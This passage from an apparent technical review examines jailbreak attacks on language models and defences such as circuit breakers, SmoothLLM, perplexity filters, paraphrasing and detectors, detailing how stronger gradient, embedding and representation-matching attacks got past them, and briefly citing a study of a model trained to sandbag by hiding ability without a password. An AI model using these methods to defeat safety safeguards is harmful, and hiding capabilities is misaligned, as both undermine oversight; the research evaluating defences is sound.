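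No single result can establish that a model is really robust, because one successful attack would disprove it. The case becomes stronger if GCG solves problems with known solutions, if better targets and larger budgets add little, and if its gradient and random versions both fail. Attacks that use other kinds of input should fail too, or the model may only have learned to resist suffixes.

Nasr and colleagues warn that defences look stronger than they are against fixed attacks or attackers with little computing power, and that people still find jailbreaks that automated searches miss. A partly robust model should give similar results under different strong attacks, as the model trained on iterative attacks did in Gomes's tests. If one well-designed attack does far better than the others, the others were probably too weak to measure the model's robustness.

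## Circuit breakers: a defence that stops the standard gradient attack

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a defence that GCG rarely gets past. Three of the researchers, including Zou, had also created GCG. Their method changes the model's internal representations of harmful answers, so that the model breaks down when it starts to write one, rather than training the model on attacks. Other researchers have since broken the defence with stronger attacks, some of which use gradients. Comparing those attacks with GCG helps explain why GCG fails.

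### Rerouting harmful representations

Each layer of a language model produces a list of thousands of numbers for every token. These lists are the model's representations of the text, and later layers use them to predict the next token. Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, but it leaves intact the representations the model uses to write harmful answers, so a jailbreak only has to get past the refusal. Zou and colleagues tried to disrupt those representations. They argued that a model uses the same ones whichever attack prompted the harmful answer, so the defence should also work against unseen attacks.

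The training needs two sets of text. One contains harmful requests and answers written by an uncensored model. The other contains text that the model should still handle normally, such as everyday conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous. Llama 3 already refuses most harmful requests, which makes it hard to trigger the representations behind a harmful answer, so the researchers dropped the requests from its harmful set and kept only the answers. They also added refusals to the other set so that the model would keep refusing.

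A frozen copy of the original model reads each text alongside the model in training. Write $h(x)$ for the frozen copy's representation of text $x$ and $h'(x)$ for the new model's. For a harmful text $x_h$, the loss is the cosine of the angle between the two, with negative values set to zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{h(x_h)\cdot h'(x_h)}{\lVert h(x_h)\rVert\,\lVert h'(x_h)\rVert}\right)$$

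For a text $x_r$ that the model should handle as before, the loss is the distance between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h(x_r) - h'(x_r)\rVert_2$$

Suppose a representation has only two numbers, and the original model produces (3, 4) for a text. If the text is harmful and the new model produces (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the rerouting loss is still high. If the new model produces (4, −3), the two representations are at right angles and the loss is zero, so it doesn't push them further apart. If the text is harmless, moving from (3, 4) to (4, 3) gives a loss of 1.41, and only staying at (3, 4) gives a loss of zero.

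At step $t$ of $T$, training minimises a weighted sum of the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The rerouting loss counts for nearly everything at first, and by the end the two losses count equally. Zou and colleagues trained for 150 steps and applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20. They kept the model's own weights fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Training took 20 minutes on one data-centre GPU, about as long as Mazeika and colleagues needed to produce a single GCG suffix.

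Neither loss specifies what the model should write in place of a harmful answer, and its output is often incoherent. Zou and colleagues examined Llama 3's representations while it read the opening of a harmful answer that they had written for it. From layer 10 onwards, the representations turned sharply away from their original direction before the model had written anything itself.

### The original results

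The researchers used *HarmBench* requests and ten tests, most of which appear below. Prefilling writes the opening of the answer and lets the model continue. The embedding attack freely adjusts 20 embeddings. Activation steering changes the model's representations directly to make refusal less likely. The TAP prompts came from attacks on another model.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers | Mistral 7B | With circuit breakers | R2D2 |
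|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% | 16.5% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 8.3% | 0% | 77.4% | 6.8% | 14.2% |
| TAP, transferred | 17.4% | 2.1% | 85.8% | 17.5% | 68.7% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 23.3% | 59.9% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% | 7.8% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% | 46.9% |
| Embedding attack | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% | 46.3% |
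| Activation steering | 91.2% | 8.7% | 73.7% | 6.2% | 30.7% |

R2D2 did slightly better than the circuit-broken Mistral against GCG, the attack it was trained against, and much worse against most other attacks. Circuit breakers also did less damage to the model's general ability. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of ten, Mistral went from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama 3 from 8.05 to 8.00, while R2D2 scored 6.00.

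How well the defence works depends on which harms the training covers. When Zou and colleagues trained a model only on cybercrime, attacks succeeded on 4.4% of cybercrime requests but 80.1% of misinformation requests. The full harmful set covers many categories, but the model could be much less protected against a kind of harm that the set's designers didn't think of.

The results suggest that the gradient attacks were underperforming. GCG succeeded more often than PAIR on both undefended models but less often on both circuit-broken ones. With an image classifier, this reversal would be a sign of gradient masking, but R2D2 shows the same pattern, probably because it overfitted.

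The embedding attack's results are more suspicious. An attacker who can set embeddings to any values should almost always succeed, but this attack failed on about a fifth of requests to the undefended Llama 3 and did worse than prefilling, which involves no search.

A test with images raises a similar doubt. Zou and colleagues applied circuit breakers to LLaVA-NeXT, a model that reads images as well as text, and attacked it by using gradients to adjust the pixels over 1,000 steps. The attack succeeded on 91.0% of 133 harmful requests without circuit breakers and 14.3% with them. A weak search over tokens can't explain the drop, because the attack changed pixels. But it aimed for a compliant opening, as GCG does, and that may have been the wrong target.

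### Repairing the embedding attack

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler reran the embedding attack on both circuit-broken models with three changes and no tuning.

The first was to the optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into moves. The original attack moved each number in proportion to its slope, and its results depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of the moves. Schwinn and Geisler used only the sign of each slope. With $e$ for the embeddings, $g$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, the two rules are

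$$e \leftarrow e - \eta\,g \qquad\text{and}\qquad e \leftarrow e - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

If the learning rate is 0.001 and a slope stays at 0.002, the first rule moves that number by 0.001 over 500 steps, and the second moves it by 0.5. Using the sign therefore lets an attack make progress even when slopes are very small, as long as they point the right way.

Schwinn and Geisler also changed the attack's starting point to an ordinary sentence asking the model to follow instructions. The original attack started from the embeddings of a row of x's, and the models tended to write the target prefix correctly and then continue with more x's.

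Finally, the new attack produced an answer every five steps of its search, whereas the original produced only one, at the end. The new attack succeeded if any of its 20 answers was harmful.

| Attack | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedding attack | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

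The second row is the most informative because the attack still gets only one answer per request. Its success rate rose by more than 40 percentage points on each model without requiring more resources. Schwinn and Geisler didn't test the two changes separately, so either better use of the gradient or fixing the row of x's could account for most of the gain.

The last step to 100% is less surprising, because the attacker can take the best of 20 answers. If each answer had only a 15% chance of being harmful, and the answers were independent, at least one of the 20 would be harmful 96% of the time. The answers aren't independent, since they come from a single search, but the attacker's advantage is still large. Judging errors don't seem to explain the result. Schwinn and Geisler found one mistake among 20 answers that the judge had marked harmful, and the attack had produced other harmful answers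 to that request.

The same attack also succeeded every time on Llama 2, Vicuna and an ordinary Mistral model, so the result doesn't show whether circuit breakers make other attacks harder. It shows only that they don't withstand an attacker with this much freedom. Schwinn and Geisler call this level of access unrealistic for closed models, whose users can only send text. It is realistic for open models, where an attacker has the weights.

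### Giving the search a better goal

An attack with real tokens is closer to what most attackers can do. Geisler and colleagues ran GCG with its usual settings against the circuit-broken Llama 3. It succeeded on 2% of 200 requests with the ordinary target prefix, compared with 35% on the undefended model. Its success rate on the circuit-broken model rose to 14% with prefixes from *AdvPrefix*, which suit the particular model, and to 23% with the researchers' own harm-based objective.

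They raised the success rate to 50% by replacing the standard target prefix with the harmful answer that undefended Llama 3 had given to the same request. This figure covers only requests on which the attack on undefended Llama 3 had succeeded, which leaves out the hardest ones. The circuit-broken model often began to stutter late in its answers, so an answer that counts as harmful could still be less useful to an attacker than one from the original model.

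Confirm Labs, a research group, had reached a similar conclusion within days of the circuit-broken models' release. In *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (2024), the group reported that the models were moderately vulnerable to an attack that aimed for a different opening to the response, such as the first item of a numbered list, and highly vulnerable to one that tried to reproduce the internal activity of a model without safety training.

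Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT*, describe how that second attack works:

1. Copy the target model and train the copy on 2,500 harmful examples, so that it answers harmful requests. Change only the early layers.
2. Have the copy write the beginning of an answer to the request, $t_1, \dots, t_K$.
3. Search for a prompt that makes the target's representations of that answer match the copy's.

If $h_{\text{target}}$ and $h_{\text{copy}}$ are the two models' representations at one chosen layer, $x$ is the request and $s$ is the text the attacker adds, the loss is

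$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl\lVert h_{\text{target}}(x, s, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}) - h_{\text{copy}}(x, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\bigr\rVert^2$$

The attack also favours prompts that raise the probability of the first few words of the answer, and it penalises prompts that read like gibberish. The attacker changes the copy's weights, but the target receives only an ordinary prompt.

Thompson and Sklar use layer 20, one of the two layers at which circuit-breaker training applies its loss. The attack therefore searches for a prompt that undoes the rerouting, which GCG's loss rewards only indirectly. It needs access to the weights to read the representations. But it proposes replacement tokens to which the target model assigns high probability, so its success isn't clear evidence that the gradient was useful.

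Thompson and Sklar also show that a fixed opening can be a poor target for a given model. For one harmful request, Llama 3 gave "Here" a probability of 4 in a million as the first word and "Sure" a probability of 8 in a thousand trillion. The loss on that word is 12.4 for "Here" and 32.5 for "Sure", so an attack aiming for "Sure" has to reduce the loss much more.

Something similar happened with JBShield, a detector that flags a prompt when the model's representations show signs of both harmful content and a jailbreak. Some GCG-based attacks on Llama 3 had a reported success rate of 0% against it. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) kept GCG's search procedure but gave it a loss designed to weaken the model's internal refusal signal and keep the harmful-content score below the detector's threshold. Across five settings, the new attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average and 53.4%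 at best.

### Harmless requests and the case for the defence

A model can resist more attacks simply by refusing more requests. Zou and colleagues checked for this with 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. With circuit breakers, Llama 3's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% and Mistral's from 2.0% to 3.4%. These increases are modest, and both rates stayed below those of R2D2 (10.6%) and Claude 3 Opus (20.6%) on the same requests.

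*Breaking Circuit Breakers* reports a much larger rise in refusals, from 4% to 38.5%, on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests designed to resemble harmful ones. The two results are compatible because few WildChat requests come near a harmful subject. The WildChat figure is a better guide to how often an ordinary user would notice the defence, while OR-Bench shows where the boundary between answering and refusing now lies.

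Several readers defended circuit breakers in the comments under the post. One said that the test of other openings proved little, because the researchers had tried several openings on a single request and reported the one that worked. This reader thought the defence should be judged by how much work it adds for an attacker, and that it would be a strong result if GCG needed four times as many runs and an opening chosen by hand for each request. One of the researchers replied that the successful opening was only the fourth one tried, and that a single failure matters when the aim is to resist the worst case.

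They also disagreed about why the model refused more. The author had found that the phrase "without breaking the law" could make the model refuse a plea for help with Covid, and suspected that it was reacting to individual words. A reader pointed out that it also refused harmful requests in French and a euphemistic question about killing someone, which a reaction to English keywords wouldn't explain. The author still thought that circuit breakers generalised better than most defences.

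I think the readers were right that circuit breakers were an improvement, because the method lowered the success rate of every attack in the original tests. But the size of the improvement is uncertain. Gray Swan, the company where Zou worked, combined circuit breakers with other methods in a version of Llama 3 called Cygnet. Every attack in the original tests had a 0% success rate against Cygnet, except the embedding attack. One commenter said that a person jailbroke it in three hours.

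### Why GCG fails

GCG's failure could come from masked gradients, a weak search, a poor target prefix or real robustness. The evidence is strongest for the poor target prefix.

On the circuit-broken Llama 3, prefilling a compliant opening succeeded 3.3% of the time, and GCG, which searches for a suffix that elicits such an opening, succeeded 2.5% of the time. Even a perfect search might therefore have gained almost nothing. The comparison isn't exact, because a suffix can also affect what the model writes after the opening, and on Mistral GCG did better than prefilling. But it is consistent with Geisler and colleagues' results, in which changing the objective while keeping GCG's search budget raised success from 2% to 23%.

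The target prefix may also be hard to reach for a reason specific to circuit breakers. The prefix restates the harmful request, and Zou and colleagues saw the model's representations change while it was still reading a similar opening. If this also happens during GCG's search, the defence could make the later words of the prefix unlikely even when the suffix gets the model to start complying.

The embedding attack is guided only by the gradient, with no random swaps that could make progress without it. Yet with a better optimiser and starting point, it succeeded on more than half of requests with one answer per request. The gradient must therefore carry useful information in at least some places, which doesn't fit complete masking.

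Circuit breakers could still make gradients smaller, which might explain why the original embedding attack was so sensitive to its learning rate. Smaller gradients alone wouldn't stop GCG. It shortlists tokens by ranking the predicted changes in loss, and dividing every gradient by 1,000 doesn't change the ranking unless the numbers become too small for the computer to represent. To disrupt GCG, the defence would have to make the gradients point in worse directions or make the loss bend more sharply between tokens. Results from the embedding attack can't rule out the second possibility, because that attack takes small steps, while GCG has to jump from one token to another.

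Geisler and colleagues' improved GCG doesn't settle this either. They found on undefended Llama 3 that a better objective can help even with random candidates, and their published comparison of random and gradient-chosen candidates doesn't cover the circuit-broken model.

A weak search probably explains part of the failure too, since prompts that break the model exist and GCG misses most of them. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), GCG never succeeded on the circuit-broken Llama 3, while an attacker model trained with text-only access succeeded on 62% of the same requests, though human checks lowered that figure. PAIR and Best-of-N reached only 5% with a similar budget, so avoiding gradients isn't enough for an attack to do well here. GCG's 0% is therefore poor evidence that the model is safe. The trained attacker's success isn't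 evidence of gradient masking either, because that attacker searches different inputs and aims for harmful answers instead of a fixed opening.

Some of the robustness is real, since the same harm-based GCG succeeded on 73% of requests to Llama 3 without circuit breakers and 23% with them. Part of that difference may come from the model refusing more borderline requests, and the defence doesn't seem to remove the model's underlying ability.

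*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested this with a model trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Before circuit-breaker training, a fixed change to the model's internal activity recovered 99% of the hidden ability without the password. Afterwards, the same change recovered none of it, and additional training recovered at most 19%. But the model still had the ability. It performed almost normally with the password, and removing the circuit-breaker adapter restored the original password lock.

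Researchers could look for masking more directly by measuring the loss surface, as *DRIFT* (2025) does for a defence of image classifiers. It moves an image in two random directions, computes the loss at each point of a 41-by-41 grid and finds a smooth, gently sloping surface. But the loss changes by only about 0.00005 across the whole grid. A surface that flat could also mean that the slope is too small for some attacks to use, so a smooth plot is not enough to rule out masking.

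No comparable measurement seems to exist for circuit breakers. The most useful one would compare GCG's predicted change in loss with the true change for a large sample of token swaps, on Llama 3 before and after circuit-breaker training. If the predictions became much worse after the training, that would suggest that circuit breakers mask the gradient GCG uses, even though they leave enough of it for an attack on embeddings to work.

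## Randomised defences, filters and detectors

Unlike circuit breakers, which change the model itself, many defences change or check the prompt before the model answers. Some add random noise, some have a second model rewrite the prompt, and some block prompts that look suspicious. An attacker often can't differentiate through these steps, so the published version of GCG can't attack the whole system, but the lack of gradients doesn't by itself remove any of the inputs that break the model.

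### Scrambling characters and taking a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, began by showing that GCG's suffixes are fragile. The suffixes they had found for Vicuna and Llama 2 worked 98% and 51% of the time. After they randomly changed 10% of the characters in each suffix, the success rate fell below 1% for some kinds of change. Their defence uses this fragility:

1. Make several copies of the prompt and randomly change a fixed percentage of the characters in each.
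2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Have a judge decide which answers are jailbreaks, and take a majority vote.
4. Return a random answer from the winning side.

SmoothLLM scrambles the whole prompt, so it doesn't have to locate the suffix. It typically runs the model at most 20 times per prompt, far fewer than GCG needs to find a suffix. With more than six copies of the prompt and randomly replaced characters, it cut GCG's success rate below 1% on both models.

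The guarantee treats each copy as a biased coin. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that one scrambled copy defeats the attack, and $N$ the number of copies. The defence succeeds if $j$, the number of copies that defeat the attack, is at least half of $N$:

$$P(\text{defence succeeds}) = \sum_{N/2\,\le\, j\,\le\, N}\frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\,(1-\alpha)^{N-j}\,\alpha^{j}$$

If each of seven copies defeats the attack with probability $\alpha = 0.8$, the vote succeeds about 97% of the time, compared with about 3% when $\alpha = 0.2$. Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so it helps only when $\alpha$ is above one half.

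This has to hold for each prompt, not just on average. Suppose scrambling always defeats 80% of an attacker's prompts and never defeats the other 20%. The average $\alpha$ is still 0.8, but the vote stops only 80% of the prompts.

The 97% figure also applies only to a single attempt. SmoothLLM makes new random changes every time, so an attacker can resend the same prompt. If each attempt has a 3.3% chance of getting through, at least one of 100 attempts will get through about 97% of the time.

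### The assumption behind the guarantee

To calculate $\alpha$, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix is "k-unstable", which means that the jailbreak fails exactly when at least $k$ of the suffix's characters have changed. The rest is counting. If the prompt has $m$ characters, $m_S$ of them in the suffix, and the defence picks $M$ positions at random, the probability that exactly $i$ of those positions fall in the suffix is

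$$\frac{\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}}{\binom{m}{M}}$$

The average GCG prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, about 96 of them in the suffix. Scrambling 5% of the prompt changes eight characters, of which four or five usually fall in the suffix. This makes $\alpha$ about 0.51 when $k = 5$, and a vote over ten copies succeeds only about 66% of the time. Scrambling 10% raises $\alpha$ to about 0.99, and the vote almost never fails.

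Real suffixes don't have such a sharp threshold. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, changed increasing numbers of characters in GCG and PAIR prompts and found that success rates fell gradually without reaching zero. One of their fitted curves for GCG on Llama 2, with $i$ characters changed, was

$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.165\,e^{-0.112\,i} + 0.043$$

With ten characters changed, the attack still succeeds about 10% of the time, and the curve never falls below 4.3%.

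They therefore proposed a weaker assumption, that after $k$ or more changes the attack succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. A developer can estimate $\varepsilon$ from known attacks, and $\alpha$ is then at least $(1-\varepsilon)$ times the probability of changing $k$ or more suffix characters. This assumption is more realistic, but the guarantee covers only attacks at least as fragile as the ones the developer measured. Ordinary GCG doesn't select for suffixes that survive scrambling, and an attacker who did might find suffixes with a much higher $\varepsilon$.

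### Attacking the vote

Robey and colleagues point out that random sampling and a majority vote make SmoothLLM non-differentiable, and conclude that GCG can't attack it directly. Attackers broke image defences with the same property by averaging over the randomness or using a differentiable approximation of the defence. Robey and colleagues therefore tried to build such an approximation themselves.

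Their first idea was to average GCG's loss over several scrambled copies. But changing characters also changes how the text splits into tokens, so the copies had different lengths and their gradients didn't line up. They then scrambled tokens instead of characters, ran GCG on that version and tried the resulting suffixes on the real defence, where they did no better than ordinary ones.

This is only weak evidence that SmoothLLM is robust, because a suffix that survives changes to its tokens may not survive changes to its characters. A search without gradients wouldn't need the stand-in. It could scramble the characters as SmoothLLM does and score each candidate by its average loss over the copies, whatever their lengths. SmoothLLM's lack of a gradient wouldn't hinder this search, but using ten copies would increase the evaluations needed to test GCG's usual 256,000 candidates to 2.56 million.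 Robey and colleagues' adaptive test used only GCG.

### Why ordinary language can survive scrambling

A role-play written in normal English has no fragile suffix. Both people and language models can still follow it when a tenth of its letters are wrong. If the model would answer the original prompt, it will probably answer most of the scrambled copies too, which puts $\alpha$ below one half and makes the vote favour the attacker.

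In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared several attacks with and without SmoothLLM. One of them, AutoDAN-Turbo, combines different jailbreak strategies. For the first three rows, the researchers developed the prompts on the undefended model. For the last row, they ran PAIR against the defended model, so it could adapt to that model.

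| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 95.2% → 8.6% | 49.4% → 0.8% | 19.4% → 12.0% | – |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 80% → 52% | 31% → 24% | 60% → 53% | 64% → 56% |
| PAIR | 98% → 52% | 12% → 6% | 32% → 24% | 56% → 34% |
| PAIR, adapted | 98% → 60% | 12% → 8% | 32% → 28% | 56% → 40% |

SmoothLLM stops some ordinary-language prompts, but it stops a far larger share of GCG suffixes on Vicuna and Llama 2. Letting PAIR adapt to the defence raised its success rate by two to eight percentage points. In Robey and colleagues' own, more favourable results, SmoothLLM cut PAIR's average success rate across four models from 53% to 21%. The defence also makes the model less useful. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it cut Vicuna's accuracy at following precise instructions from 38.1% to 19.8%.

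Scrambling can even help an attack. In *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), a meaning-based attack succeeded 92% of the time without a defence and 96–100% against three versions of SmoothLLM. The researchers suggest that scrambled prompts may be unlike anything in the model's safety training. Judging errors can also inflate such figures. Robey and colleagues found that a heavily scrambled prompt often made the model reply that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some judges count that reply as a jailbreak.

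*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested newer models with 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources. The average success rate across six open models was 13.3% without a defence and 15.2% with SmoothLLM. Four of the models refused every prompt without a defence, so the average depends mostly on the other two. With SmoothLLM, the success rate rose from 24% to 38% on Phi-4 and fell from 56% to 49% on Granite 4.1.

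The 14-point rise in Phi-4's rate with SmoothLLM may be due to chance. In the same study, a filter that flagged nothing in 3,000 checks appeared to cut Phi-4's rate by 13 points, from 24% to 11%. The rise therefore doesn't show that SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe. The study is better evidence that SmoothLLM gave little protection against these prompts.

One response is to replace character noise with changes that keep the meaning. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes a vote over paraphrases, summaries and similar rewrites. In tests by Lin and colleagues, the best version cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 98% to 22%. Lin and colleagues' own defence, which scrambles each copy and then rewrites it, lowered the rate to 20%, or 22% when PAIR could adapt. But rewriting helps only if it breaks whatever made the jailbreak work. In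 Pratap and colleagues' audit, the average attack success rate was 16.0% with semantic smoothing, slightly higher than with no defence.

### Perplexity filters, paraphrasing and retokenisation

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested three simpler defences in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* and tried to adapt GCG to each.

A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds improbable. For a prompt with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, perplexity is

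$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. GCG suffixes look like gibberish, and Pratap and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which nearly 90% of them had a perplexity above 1,000. Jain and colleagues tested a filter whose threshold was the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in their test set, and it caught essentially every GCG prompt. A second version, which checked ten tokens at a time, caught them all. The two versions also blocked 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions.

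The researchers then added perplexity to GCG's loss, so that it would look for suffixes that were both effective and fluent:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{perplexity}}$$

With $w = 0.1$, nearly all the suffixes passed the simple filter, but only about 20% passed the one that checked 10 tokens at a time. Larger values of $w$ made the attack no better than sending the plain request. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the attack's success rate from 32% to 52% and the share of suffixes that passed the stricter filter from 17% to 32%.

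Paraphrasing has another model rewrite the prompt, which usually loses the suffix. Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Model | GCG suffix | GCG suffix, then paraphrasing | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing removed almost all of the adversarial suffix's effect. Alpaca answers most harmful requests even without the suffix, so paraphrasing had few refusals to restore. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by roughly 10–15%.

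An attacker can respond by searching for a string that makes the paraphraser output a working suffix. With Llama 2 as the paraphraser, GCG found a string that made it output all ten tokens of a chosen target. This is only one example, but it shows that the attack is possible for someone with the paraphraser's weights.

Retokenisation keeps the text the same but splits it into tokens differently, for instance by breaking "studying" into "study" and "ing". At its best setting, it cut GCG's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but on Falcon the rate rose from 70% to 78%. Vicuna also answered 11% of plain harmful requests, up from 6%. Jain and colleagues tried an attack made of single characters separated by spaces, which leaves little to split, but it did no better against the defence than the original suffixes.

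### Are obstacles worth more in text?

Attackers quickly get past filters and preprocessing steps in image models, because they can adjust every pixel smoothly and satisfy several goals at once. Jain and colleagues argued that these defences might work better for text. GCG has to choose among discrete tokens, has trouble lowering two losses together, and needs five to six orders of magnitude more computation than a typical image attack. A defence that further increases the computation needed could therefore stop a real attacker with limited computing power.

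They also argued that researchers shouldn't expect a text defence to withstand an attacker with full white-box access. Someone who has a model's weights can remove its safety training by training it further, so they don't need a jailbreak. They thought it more useful to ask whether a defence holds when its details are secret. But they warned that better optimisers for text could weaken the whole argument.

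Nurlanov and colleagues tested RAILS on Llama 2 behind a perplexity filter that would reject 5% of real users' prompts. RAILS succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 14% for GCG and 0% for BEAST, which, like RAILS, doesn't use gradients.

BEAST had a 0% success rate on Llama 2 even without the filter, so its result doesn't show whether the filter works. Without the filter, RAILS succeeded 90.2% of the time and GCG 43.9%, which explains part of the gap between their filtered rates. The filter left RAILS with about 42% of its original success rate and GCG with about 32%. RAILS also keeps many candidate suffixes, which gives it more chances to have one that passes.

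Even so, 38% is a high success rate for an attack whose loss contains no perplexity term. Chen and colleagues' gradient-free search also usually succeeded against Llama 3 behind a similar filter. These results weaken the claim that text optimisers can't get past a filter. But filtering still stopped more than half of the RAILS attacks that would otherwise have worked, so the results don't refute the argument that it makes attacks harder.

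Attackers can also avoid optimising strings of tokens. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the perplexity filter stopped every GCG attack on Vicuna but reduced PAIR's success rate only from 98% to 96%. PAIR's prompts are already fluent, so it avoids the difficulty of making a GCG suffix fluent. Robey and colleagues found one exception on GPT-3.5, where the filter cut PAIR's success rate from 76% to 15%.

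### Hiding the gradient or removing working inputs

These defences can hide the gradient from an attacker, shrink the set of inputs that jailbreak the model, or both, but only shrinking that set makes the model more robust.

In SmoothLLM, the scrambling makes most GCG suffixes fail, and the vote makes the system non-differentiable. If a developer replaced the vote with a smooth average of the copies' scores, an attacker could estimate a gradient again, but fragile suffixes would still fail. Robey and colleagues' main test also shows that the protection comes from the scrambling rather than from hiding the gradient, because they ran GCG on undefended models with full access to gradients and added the defence only afterwards.

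But a test like this covers only suffixes that an attacker found without considering the defence, so it can't show how many scramble-resistant suffixes exist. To find out, someone has to search for them on the defended system, ideally with a method that doesn't need its gradient.

A perplexity filter blocks improbable text, however the attacker found it, but does little to hide gradients. Its score comes from a language model's probabilities, so an attacker with that model's weights can differentiate the score, as Jain and colleagues did.

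Erase-and-check, another defence in Pratap and colleagues' audit, has a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the attacker searches. It deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit, and runs a safety filter on each version. If an attacker adds a suffix within that limit to a harmful request, one of the versions is the original request. The defence is therefore at least as good at catching the attack as the filter is at catching the plain request, even if the attacker designed the suffix specifically for the defence.

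The guarantee doesn't help when the harmful request is part of a role-play, because deleting the end of the prompt doesn't leave a plain request behind. In the audit, the average attack success rate was 13.2% with erase-and-check and 13.3% without it, and deleting more of the prompt made no difference. Checking more versions also makes a false alarm more likely. If the filter wrongly flagged each version 1% of the time, independently, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. Lin and colleagues found that erase-and-check roughly halved Vicuna's accuracy at following instructions.

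### Detectors that use gradients or probabilities

A defence can also use gradients without hiding them. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, detect jailbreaks by measuring how sharply the model's chance of refusing changes when they nudge the prompt. They sample several answers to a prompt and calculate $f$, the share that aren't refusals. If $f$ is below one half, they reject the prompt. Otherwise they add small random vectors $u_i$ to the prompt's embeddings $e$ and estimate the gradient from the changes in $f$:

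$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{f(e+\mu u_i)-f(e)}{\mu}\,u_i$$

Here $\mu$ sets the size of the nudge and $P$ is the number of nudges. The detector rejects the prompt if $g$ is above a cutoff. The developer sets this cutoff using harmless prompts, so that the detector rejects no more than, say, 5% of them. Harmful prompts tended to have larger gradients than harmless ones, which is expected if many jailbreaks only just get past the model's refusals.

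Gradient Cuff cut the average success rate of six attacks on Vicuna from 76.7% to 25.7%. It doesn't change the model's weights, so an attacker who has them can still compute GCG's usual gradient. The attacker must also pass Gradient Cuff's test, which isn't differentiable because it depends on sampled answers and a search for refusal phrases. But the attacker could estimate a gradient for the test as Hu and colleagues do, by making small changes and measuring the results. The main drawback of the defence is computation, since sampling ten answers for the original prompt and for each of nine slightly altered copies takes 100 runs.

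*SelfGrader* needs no gradients. It has a guard model grade a request's harmfulness from 0 to 9 and averages the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gives each digit. It grades harmlessness the same way, reverses that grade, and averages the two. A request with 7 for harmfulness and 3 for harmlessness, which reverses to 6, scores 6.5. This score varies fairly smoothly with the model's probabilities, so an attacker with the guard model's weights could probably use its gradient. How good the detector is depends on how many harmful requests can get a low score and still work on the main model, not on whether its gradient is usable.

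Combining defences can reduce that number. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, evaluated 19 attacks and 15 defences and found that no single defence was best, but some combinations gave much more safety with little loss of usefulness. A perplexity filter and a guard model, for example, catch different kinds of prompt, and an attacker has to get past both. However, two filters that each block 5% of harmless prompts may together block as many as 10%. Luo and Han also chose their five main attacks for their success on undefended models, so an attacker who designed prompts for a particular combination might do better.

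## Withholding weights, probabilities and feedback

When a company offers a model only through a website or an API (an interface that lets other programs send it requests), outsiders can't compute the model's gradients. This is the most common way of hiding gradients. It doesn't change the model, so an input that would jailbreak the model if its weights were public still works when they are secret. The protection therefore depends on how hard such inputs are to find without the weights.

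Companies can withhold more than the weights, and each restriction leaves an attacker with fewer methods:

| What the company withholds | What the attacker loses | What the attacker can still do to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Gradients, attacks on embeddings, and the option of training the safety away | Random search guided by token probabilities |
| Token probabilities | The loss | Searches guided by a judge, such as PAIR and TAP, and repeated tries |
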